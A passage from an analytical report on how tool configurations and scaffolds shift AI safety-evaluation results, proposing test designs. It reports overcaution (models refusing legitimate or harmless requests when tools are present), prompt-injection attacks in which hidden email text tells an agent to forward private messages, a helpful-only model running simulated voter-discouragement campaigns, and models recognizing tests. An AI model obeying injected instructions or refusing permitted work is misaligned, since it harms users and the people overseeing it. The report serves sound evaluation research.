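| Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% | 85.7% |

The 90.3% for Mythos 5.1 and the 94.67% from the chat test come from tests that differ in more than tools. The coding requests are all about cybersecurity, while the chat requests range from illegal drugs to violent extremism. Claude Code has its own system prompt, and the API test had none. Concluding from the two scores that tools made the model about four points less safe would repeat most of the mistakes in the early comparisons of chatbots with agents.

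The two scores count different things. In the coding test, Anthropic reports refusals. In the chat test, it counts replies that didn't facilitate the harm, and a reply can refuse and still fail. In one case, the model declined to give an injection dose for a drug but then described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic says its grading was deliberately strict and that many such replies discouraged drug use.

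Opus 5 refused the fewest malicious requests in the coding test and the most in the computer-use test. This could mean that the kind of tool matters, or only that Opus 5 is more permissive about cybersecurity than about surveillance. The two tests used different requests, so the results fit either explanation.

The coding test would be the easiest to turn into a comparison of the model with and without tools. Malware is text, so a model can write it in a chat reply as well as in a file. Anthropic could send many of the same malicious requests with no tools and the same system prompt, though it would have to remove any instructions that refer to tools. With only 61 malicious requests, the comparison might miss a small effect. The margin of error on the 90.3% is somewhere between 2 and 7 percentage points, depending on how much the model's answers to the same request varied over the ten runs.

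Misuse tests of agents can still reveal behavior that chat tests miss. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model handled harmful single requests in chat only slightly less safely than Opus 5. Among the models Anthropic compared as agents, however, it refused the smallest share of malicious requests and completed the largest share of permitted security tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model has the best scores to date on the company's automated behavioral audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. A reader who saw only that announcement would probably expect the model to be good at refusing malicious agent tasks.

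The effect isn't always in the same direction. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused too many legitimate ones.

### When another model answers

Prompt-injection tests can't be run without tools, because the hostile instructions arrive in a tool result. In the usual example, a user asks an agent to summarize an inbox, and one of the emails contains hidden text telling the agent to forward private messages. The tester measures whether the agent obeys that text, which it sees only after a tool has returned a result, so the test doesn't measure the effect of tool definitions alone.

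These tests nevertheless showed that the model named in the results may not be the one that answered, a problem that affects any comparison of tool configurations. Fable 5.1 has classifiers, separate programs that check for dangerous requests. When one flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead.

In a coding test of Fable 5.1 by the security company Gray Swan, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded 9.26% of the time, but Opus 4.8 served 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Fable 5.1 answered only 369 requests, and none of those attacks succeeded. The 9.26% rate fairly describes the product, since users get the same substitution, but it is very weak evidence about Fable 5.1 itself.

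How often the older model, Opus 4.8, is substituted depends on what the agent is doing. On a separate injection benchmark, about half of the coding runs went to Opus 4.8, compared with under 10% of those involving computer use or other tools. If a researcher compared Fable 5.1's refusals with coding tools and with a calendar, and the coding tools triggered the classifiers more often, part of the difference would come from Opus 4.8. Anthropic avoided this in its chat and misuse tests by running them without the extra safeguards, which meant testing something slightly different from what customers use.

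Gray Swan also found that it had mislabeled some earlier runs of Claude 5 models as "without thinking". The models had reasoned before answering, because Anthropic had changed the API's default and Gray Swan's requests didn't specify the setting.

The reasoning setting can make a large difference. Against a stronger version of the attacker, Sonnet 5 gave in to 19% of attempts with reasoning and 40% without. Opus 5 showed a slight change in the opposite direction, giving in to 91% with reasoning and 85% without. A specialist testing company published results obtained with the wrong setting and discovered the error only later. Other testers could plausibly make the same kind of mistake with tools, some of which also have defaults that change.

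Anthropic deliberately varied one part of the configuration by running the coding attacks with and without probes, which inspect each tool result for injected instructions before the model acts on it. With probes, the first attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 fell from 9.26% to 2.05%. The requests, tools and model selection stayed the same while this one safeguard changed. A test of tool availability would likewise need to change one thing and hold the rest constant.

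### Capability tests and reduced safety training

Testers use capability tests with tools to find the worst a model could do, so they often remove the behavior that matters here, the model's tendency to refuse. In its test of influence campaigns, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced training to refuse. The model ran campaigns on simulated social media over several weeks of simulated time, creating accounts, posting messages and dealing with bans. In one campaign, to discourage voters from supporting a candidate, it scored a median of 29.5 out of 32 at the hardest level.

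The ordinary versions of the model refused to take part in the campaign. A helpful-only model is the right choice for measuring skill, but testing one can't establish whether social media tools make an ordinary model more willing to run such a campaign.

Tools can also make a model look less capable than it is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology and chemistry problems. The teams reported "significant operational issues", which Anthropic attributes partly to particular products and tool use, not necessarily to the model's ability. Most participants still said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model. If the tools had worked better, the measured risk might have been higher.

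### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI also reports results for harmful requests to agents separately from results for other harmful requests. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says the model acts more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when a user asks it, as an agent, to help plan a violent attack or commit fraud. OpenAI separately reports that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests taken from real use and from people hired to attack the model, and that it refused fewer harmless requests.

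Both results compare a new model with an old one. If the two models had the same tools in each test, the comparison is fair, but it doesn't measure the effect of the tools. Suppose enabling a payment tool lowered both models' refusal rates by 20 points. The new model would still do better than the old one in chat and as an agent, and the comparison wouldn't show the drop.

Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a clarification about its alignment tests, that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". This caution applies to a new set of tools, which is a change of setting. OpenAI also advised readers to weigh the results alongside the remaining failures, the limits of its monitoring, and evidence that the model sometimes recognizes tests.

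Sometimes an AI company writes a system card for a particular set of tools. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, published in July 2025, covers a product that combines a web browser, a terminal for running code, and connections to outside services such as Google Drive. OpenAI kept the controls from Operator, its earlier browser agent, and added safeguards for new risks, including those from the terminal. The company therefore treats access to a tool as a change in risk, but mainly because of what the agent can do with a terminal. A model might also become more or less willing to help just because a terminal is available.

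### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators are more independent than a company's own testers, but they usually test what the company gives them. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, had ten business days of API access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. It used five tasks to judge whether the model would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic. One was a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. METR says its summary doesn't assess whether the model has particular alignment properties, so a change in refusals would have been outside its scope.

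The timing of a test also matters. In November, METR (2026) published observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 that it had made on September 23, using an early snapshot. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. A few more weeks of training probably wouldn't undo a gain in skill, but they could easily change how a model responds to tool definitions, since that response seems to come at least partly from training.

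Governments have been more directly involved in testing agents against prompt injection. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Britain's AI Security Institute and several AI companies helped Gray Swan build its benchmark. People in public competitions had tried to trick agents into irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that worked across several models, in 37 scenarios based on realistic tasks.

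With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1. The rate was 4.1% when the model operated a graphical interface, 0.3% in coding and zero with other tools, so an average across tool configurations can greatly understate the risk in one of them. Each group has its own scenarios and attacks, so these figures don't show that a graphical interface makes the model more vulnerable to attack.

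Comparisons between companies are less certain. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with their standard classifiers but without protections specific to prompt injection. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested the other companies' models in their public versions, with whatever safeguards those companies add. If some of those models had extra protection, the comparison would understate Claude's lead. The comparison also leaves out models that the contestants had attacked directly, because attacks tailored to a model work better against it.

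Anthropic now requires outside evaluators to keep its blocking classifiers on, as part of tighter security for external testing. This brings their tests closer to real use, but an evaluator who sees behavior change when a tool is enabled can't switch the classifiers off to check whether they caused the change.

### What the EU code asks for

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic lists it among the rules its compliance framework covers. Under the code's safety and security chapter, companies should match their evaluations to how they expect people to use the model, for example by testing it with equivalent scaffolding and tool access. The chapter also lists access to tools among the things that can increase a model's risk.

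This sensible requirement rules out testing only a bare chatbot if the company plans to sell an agent. But a company could meet it by testing the agent with all its tools enabled and never running the same requests without them. The code is meant to make tests realistic, whereas measuring the effect of a tool definition requires a comparison that may include an unrealistic condition, such as a coding agent that can't run programs.

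The chapter also covers only the most capable models and large-scale dangers, such as biological weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. It would not cover a model that refuses to name a weather instrument because it has a weather tool, or most of the changes in tone and self-description that users might notice.

Companies that sign the code describe their evaluations in reports to the EU's AI Office but don't have to publish those reports in full. Regulators may therefore know more than outside researchers about which tools a company enabled in a given test.

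## Whether safety evaluations should cover every tool configuration

The list of tools that Simon Willison obtained from the Claude app has 23 entries. If a user could turn each one on or off, there would be 2²³, or about 8.4 million, configurations. Testing each with 1,000 prompts would take about 8.4 billion runs. At 100 runs a second, the testing would last more than two and a half years, and a 24th tool would double that time. The wording of the tool definitions and instructions can also change behavior, and these figures don't include variations in it.

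Engineers face the same problem with software settings and factory processes, and they have two established ways to pick a small set of combinations to test. A covering array includes every combination of values for any small group of settings at least once. A screening design lets them estimate the separate effect of each setting.

### An example with three tools

Suppose a product has web search, email and code execution. Three tools give eight configurations. The table shows four of them, with invented refusal rates on a set of harmful requests:

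| Configuration | Web search | Email | Code execution | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | on | on | 40% |
| 2 | on | off | off | 60% |
| 3 | off | on | off | 60% |
| 4 | off | off | on | 60% |

For any two tools, these four rows include both on, both off, and each on without the other, so the table is a covering array of strength two. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) defines an array of on/off settings as having strength t if every set of t columns contains all 2ᵗ patterns.

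Suppose web search and email together lower the refusal rate by 20 points, and the tools have no other effect. The test detects the drop because both tools are on in the first row. It doesn't identify the cause, since either of the other pairs, or all three tools together, could have produced the same four refusal rates. It would also miss a problem that occurs only when web search and email are on and code execution is off, because no row tests that combination.

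The same four rows can serve as a screening design. A tool's estimated effect is the average refusal rate in the rows where it is on minus the average in the rows where it is off. For web search, this is (40 + 60)/2 − (60 + 60)/2 = −10 points. The estimates for email and code execution are also −10 points, even though code execution has no effect in this example.

The false result for code execution is a case of complete confounding, in which a calculated effect could come from either of two causes or from a mixture of both (Rocke, 2025, *Fractional Factorial Designs*). Here the design can't distinguish the effect of code execution from the interaction between web search and email. The estimates are reliable only if the tools don't interact, so that their effects add up.

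### The same methods with 23 tools

Eight configurations are enough to cover every pair among 23 tools. Choi, Kim and Oh (2011), in *Structures and lower bounds for binary covering arrays*, give the exact rule, which other mathematicians had proved by 1973. The largest number of tools that m configurations can cover is

C(m − 1, ⌊m/2⌋ − 1)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and ⌊m/2⌋ is half of m, rounded down. Seven configurations can therefore cover up to C(6, 2) = 15 tools, and eight can cover up to C(7, 3) = 35.

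A tester can build the eight configurations by turning on every tool in the first, then assigning each tool a different set of three from the other seven and turning it on only in those three. Any two tools are both on in the first configuration. Their sets of three differ, so each tool is on somewhere without the other. Two sets of three include at most six of the seven configurations, so both tools are off in at least one. With more than 20 tools, this method never produces a configuration with every tool off, so a tester who wants that baseline needs a ninth configuration.

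Testing every pair of settings may not be enough. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards agency NIST, reports that one or two settings caused most of the software failures NIST studied, and that three or more caused progressively fewer. NIST has not seen a failure that required more than six. It therefore suggests testing all combinations of four to six settings for strong assurance, though this doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

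Those findings come from conventional software, where a test usually either passes or fails. Enabling a tool might instead lower a model's refusal rate by a few percentage points, so the findings may not apply. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) applies covering arrays to self-driving systems and notes that testers typically use these arrays to supplement other methods, such as random testing.

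The standard screening design for 23 tools is a Plackett–Burman design with 24 configurations. Minitab's *What is a Plackett-Burman design?* gives a sequence of 23 plus and minus signs that generates it. Each new row shifts the sequence by one place, and the final row has only minus signs. If each row is a configuration and plus means on, each tool is on in 12 configurations and off in 12, so every configuration contributes to the estimates of all 23 tools' effects.

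With 1,000 prompts per configuration, each estimate compares 12,000 runs with 12,000 others. Testing each tool alone against a no-tool baseline would also take 24 configurations, but would compare only 1,000 runs with 1,000 others, so its margins of error would be about three and a half times as large.

This precision depends on the tools not interacting much. In a 24-run design, the joint effect of two tools slightly distorts the estimates for several others. JMP's *Plackett-Burman Designs* describes a 12-run experiment with ten factors, where 36 interactions could partly distort the estimate for a single factor. Chiang and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to expect interactions with language models, since a list of browser actions seemed to matter only in combination with other changes.

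Another drawback is that every configuration except the last has exactly 12 tools enabled, so the design includes nothing similar to the setup of someone who enables only web search.

A result in *Projective Properties of Certain Orthogonal Arrays* (Tyssedal and Box, 1996) implies that the 24 configurations also contain every on/off pattern of any three tools. If the first analysis points to three tools, the tester already has some data on each of their eight combinations.

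| Approach for 23 tools | Configurations | Runs with 1,000 prompts each | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every configuration | 8,388,608 | 8.4 billion | Cost |
| Covering array for pairs | 8 | 8,000 | Can miss effects that need three or more tools; seldom identifies the cause |
| Plackett–Burman design | 24 | 24,000 | Can mistake a joint effect for a separate one |
| One tool at a time, plus a baseline | 24 | 24,000 | Misses all joint effects; less precise |

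### A large test of scaffolds

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured how much the software around a model changes its scores on safety benchmarks. Six models, as they stood in February 2026, answered questions in four setups:

- **Direct.** The model answered in one call, with no scaffold.
- **ReAct.** The model could reason, call a tool and continue, for up to five rounds.
- **Multi-agent.** A second copy of the model criticized the answer, and the first could revise it once.
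- **Map-reduce.** The model split the question into smaller ones, answered them separately and combined the results.

The four benchmarks tested social bias, belief in common misconceptions, refusals, and sycophancy (here, agreeing with the user's opinion). Across 60,112 scored answers, the share counted as safe was 75.9% with direct prompting, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent setup, and 68.6% with map-reduce.

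The 0.8-point drops for the ReAct and multi-agent scaffolds were statistically significant. But Gringras had decided in advance that a difference within 2 points was too small to matter, and both scaffolds passed a test for equivalence within that margin. On individual benchmarks, only four of the eight comparisons for these scaffolds passed.

The share of variance that scaffold type explains is a poor guide to risk. Scaffold type explained 0.5% of the variance in the answers, even though one scaffold, map-reduce, produced about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1%, but the benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty and in what counts as safe. With direct prompting, models passed 90.8% of the bias questions and 33.8% of the sycophancy questions, and a gap that large will account for much of the variance in almost any experiment.

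The averages also hide opposite changes in different models. The table gives the share of answers that resisted sycophancy, with Gemini left out because the wrong version had answered those questions:

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 47.2% | 50.2% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 41.6% | 45.5% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 41.4% | 37.0% | 30.4% |
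| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 30.0% | 31.8% | 33.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 10.8% | 15.6% | 29.8% |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 34.2% |

Under map-reduce, Opus lost 16.8 points and Llama gained 18.8, but the average moved by only 0.4, so a company that relied on the average would have missed both changes.

Some of the overall drop under map-reduce occurred because three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, and the calls that handled the smaller questions rarely included the answer options. When Gringras restored the options for a sample of bias and misconception questions, four of five models recovered 40% to 91% of their losses, and the fifth, Llama, recovered none.

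### How far this applies to tools

Only the ReAct scaffold had tools: a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search that covered only the prompt. Of the 14,441 ReAct runs with the relevant data, 3,517 included a tool call. In the other 76%, the model had tools but didn't use them, which is close to the situation this report is about.

ReAct's small average effect is therefore mild evidence that a few harmless tools don't change scores much on these benchmarks. It doesn't contradict the KU Leuven experiment, where refusals fell in all eight models once tools were visible. The tools in that experiment could carry out the harmful request, whereas a calculator is little help with harmful requests.

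The format of the tool descriptions may also have differed. Gringras's scaffold parsed tool calls from the model's ordinary text, so it probably described the tools in plain text too. Pan and colleagues found that JSON definitions had a larger effect than plain-text ones. ReAct also added its own instructions, and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the tools.

The 35.6-point difference comes from map-reduce, which had no tools. It shows that one configuration can push two models in opposite directions, but not that tools have this effect. ReAct's overall effects were much smaller, ranging from −2.8 points for Mistral to +2.4 for Llama.

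### Which configurations deserve a test

The argument for testing every configuration is that nobody can reliably predict which ones will cause trouble. Claude Opus 5 refused the fewest malicious requests in Anthropic's coding test and the most in its computer-use test, though the two tests used different requests. A user who wants harmful help can also switch tools on and off until some combination works, so the weakest configuration may matter more than the average. The argument is convincing for a product with three tools that can move money or delete files, where testing all eight configurations is practical. Ten tools give 1,024 configurations, and the closest practical substitute for testing them all is a covering array.

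A company could instead test the configurations that people use. Gringras similarly recommends that tests before release cover the setups developers intend to use, not only the worst cases. The company can count configurations in its logs, and if three of them account for nearly all conversations, testing those three will show what nearly all users experience. But even a rare configuration can affect many people in a large product. Developers who use the API also write their own tool definitions, which the company can't fully anticipate.

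Testing only the bare model and a worst case takes even fewer tests, but it assumes that a model that behaves acceptably at both extremes will also do so in between. This works fairly well for dangerous capabilities, because more tools usually let a model do more. With refusals, nobody knows in advance which configuration is worst. In Paturi and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lost most of its correct answers when given a single narrow tool, and adding 22 more might have made this worse or better. The worst case can also depend on the model. On sycophancy, map-reduce gave Opus its lowest score and Llama its highest.

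Monitoring a model in use covers far more conversations than testing does. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a test with 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of missing it, while a product with a million conversations a day will produce about 100 failures. Monitoring also covers combinations that no tester thought of. But it finds harm only after a user has received the reply, and it easily misses cases where the model withheld a correct answer, because the user may just leave.

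A company can't tell from logs alone whether a tool caused a failure, because people who enable a payment tool, for example, probably ask for different things than people who don't. It could find out by removing an unneeded tool from a small random share of conversations and comparing the results with conversations that kept it.

Of the four approaches, testing the configurations people use seems the best starting point for most products. The tests also need matched controls without tools, to show what the tools change, and a few unusual configurations, because usage figures don't show where the model is weakest. Developers can then monitor for problems the tests missed.

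### Cost, false alarms and changing tool lists

Cost is a weak reason not to test eight tool configurations, though it is a strong reason not to test millions. Gringras collected 60,112 scored answers as a master's student with fellowship support. Staff time may cost more than the runs, because someone has to build simulated tools and check the scoring. Testing only the model's first reply avoids much of this work, since it requires tool definitions but no working tools.

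Testers can also leave out combinations that the product doesn't allow. If the budget covers only part of a test set, they can rank the tests and run the most useful ones first, a common practice according to *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026).

A second objection is that many comparisons will produce false alarms. If none of 23 tools has any effect and a tester checks each at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²³, or 69%, assuming the checks are independent. The Holm correction, which Gringras used for the main comparisons, brings this down to 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/23, the next smallest with 0.05/22, and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. (A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.)

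Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real effects easier to miss, which is a serious disadvantage in a safety test. JMP describes a common alternative for screening, which is to start with a looser threshold, such as 10%, and then retest the flagged effects under a stricter one. Only about one false alarm in 20 would be flagged again in a second test at the 5% level on new prompts.

Neither method protects against faulty scoring. In a side experiment, Gringras found a 48-point gap between two agent frameworks on factual questions. He then read the raw replies and discovered that the scoring program had counted the pronoun "I" as an answer choice. Fixing the error reduced the gap to 15 points.

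The third objection is that tool lists change faster than anyone can test them. *Better Safe Than Sorry! Automated Identification of Functionality-Breaking Security-Configuration Rules* (2023) uses covering arrays to test security settings and notes that testers must generate new arrays whenever they add or remove a rule.

For on/off tools, the eight-configuration method makes it easier to add new ones. It can handle up to 35 tools, so a product with 23 still has 12 of the possible sets of three free. A new tool takes one of these sets and is on in four of the eight configurations. The inputs for the other four don't change, so the tester can keep those results and rerun only half of the test. The number of configurations also grows slowly, since 12 are enough to cover every pair among 462 tools.

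A new model version or a change to shared instructions still requires a full rerun. An API provider may change its hidden text about tools without telling developers, so testers should record the input token count and check regularly whether it has changed.

### A minimum test plan

Suppose a company sells an assistant with five tools: web search, email, a calendar, order lookup and refunds. Customers can combine them in 32 ways, but three configurations are common:

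- **Search:** web search only.
- **Office:** web search, email and the calendar.
- **Store:** web search, order lookup and refunds.

All three share a basic system prompt that doesn't mention tools, and each adds its own instructions about using them. A reasonable minimum test has six steps:

1. **Write the prompts.** Collect 500 harmful requests that a model could fulfill in words and 500 harmless questions with known answers that need no tool. Keep their wording identical in every condition. Add 100 tasks per configuration that do need its tools.
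2. **Build three versions of each common configuration.** The first is the product as sold. The second has the tool definitions but not the instructions about them. The third is the matched no-tool control, with neutral text of the same length in place of the definitions.
3. **Run a plain baseline twice.** This is the basic system prompt with nothing added. Differences between the two runs show how often answers change by chance, and differences from the matched controls show whether length matters.
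4. **Add three unusual configurations.** These are all five tools, email with order lookup, and the calendar with refunds. Together with Office, Store and the plain baseline, they include every on/off combination of every pair of tools.
5. **Score the first reply, before any tool result.** Apply one rule to the text and any tool calls together. For harmless questions, record whether the answer is correct and whether the model makes a false statement about what it can do. Have a person read a sample, including replies whose outcome changed.
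6. **Choose the main comparisons in advance.** There are six here: definitions only against the matched control, for harmful and harmless prompts, in each common configuration. Apply the Holm correction, and decide how large a change would matter. This example uses 5 points.

The nine versions of the common configurations take 9,000 runs, the two baselines 2,000 and the unusual configurations 3,000. The tasks that need tools run only in the six versions that have them, so they add 600. The total is 14,600 runs, about a quarter of the number of scored answers in Gringras's main experiment.

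Five hundred prompts are too few to show equivalence within a margin as strict as the 2 points Gringras used. If a fifth of the prompts change outcome in either direction, the standard error of the difference is √100/500, or 2 points. At that rate, showing equivalence would take about 1,350 prompts even if the observed difference were zero.

The main results might look like this, with invented numbers and p-values from McNemar's test:

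| Configuration | Prompts | Worse with tools | Better with tools | Net change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | harmful | 25 | 21 | −0.8 points | 0.56 |
| Search | harmless | 9 | 7 | −0.4 points | 0.62 |
| Office | harmful | 45 | 20 | −5.0 points | 0.002 |
| Office | harmless | 14 | 8 | −1.2 points | 0.20 |
| Store | harmful | 12 | 30 | +3.6 points | 0.005 |
| Store | harmless | 52 | 10 | −8.4 points | below 0.001 |

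Both Store results and the Office result for harmful requests remain significant after the Holm correction. Search passes a test for equivalence within 5 points on both kinds of prompt. Store would look like the safest of the three if only harmful requests were tested, but enabling its tools also made the model lose correct answers to more than 8% of the harmless questions.

For Office, the company should first repeat the test on new harmful requests. If the drop persists, it can run all eight combinations of the three tools to find which are responsible. Testing with the tool definitions present but calls blocked would show whether the drop depends on the model being able to use the tools.

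For Store, the results for the product as sold may already show whether its instructions reduce or increase the loss. If the loss remains, the company could add a sentence saying that the tools don't limit which questions the assistant may answer. It should then also rerun the tasks that need tools, because similar instructions made some models worse at such tasks in Paturi and colleagues' experiment.
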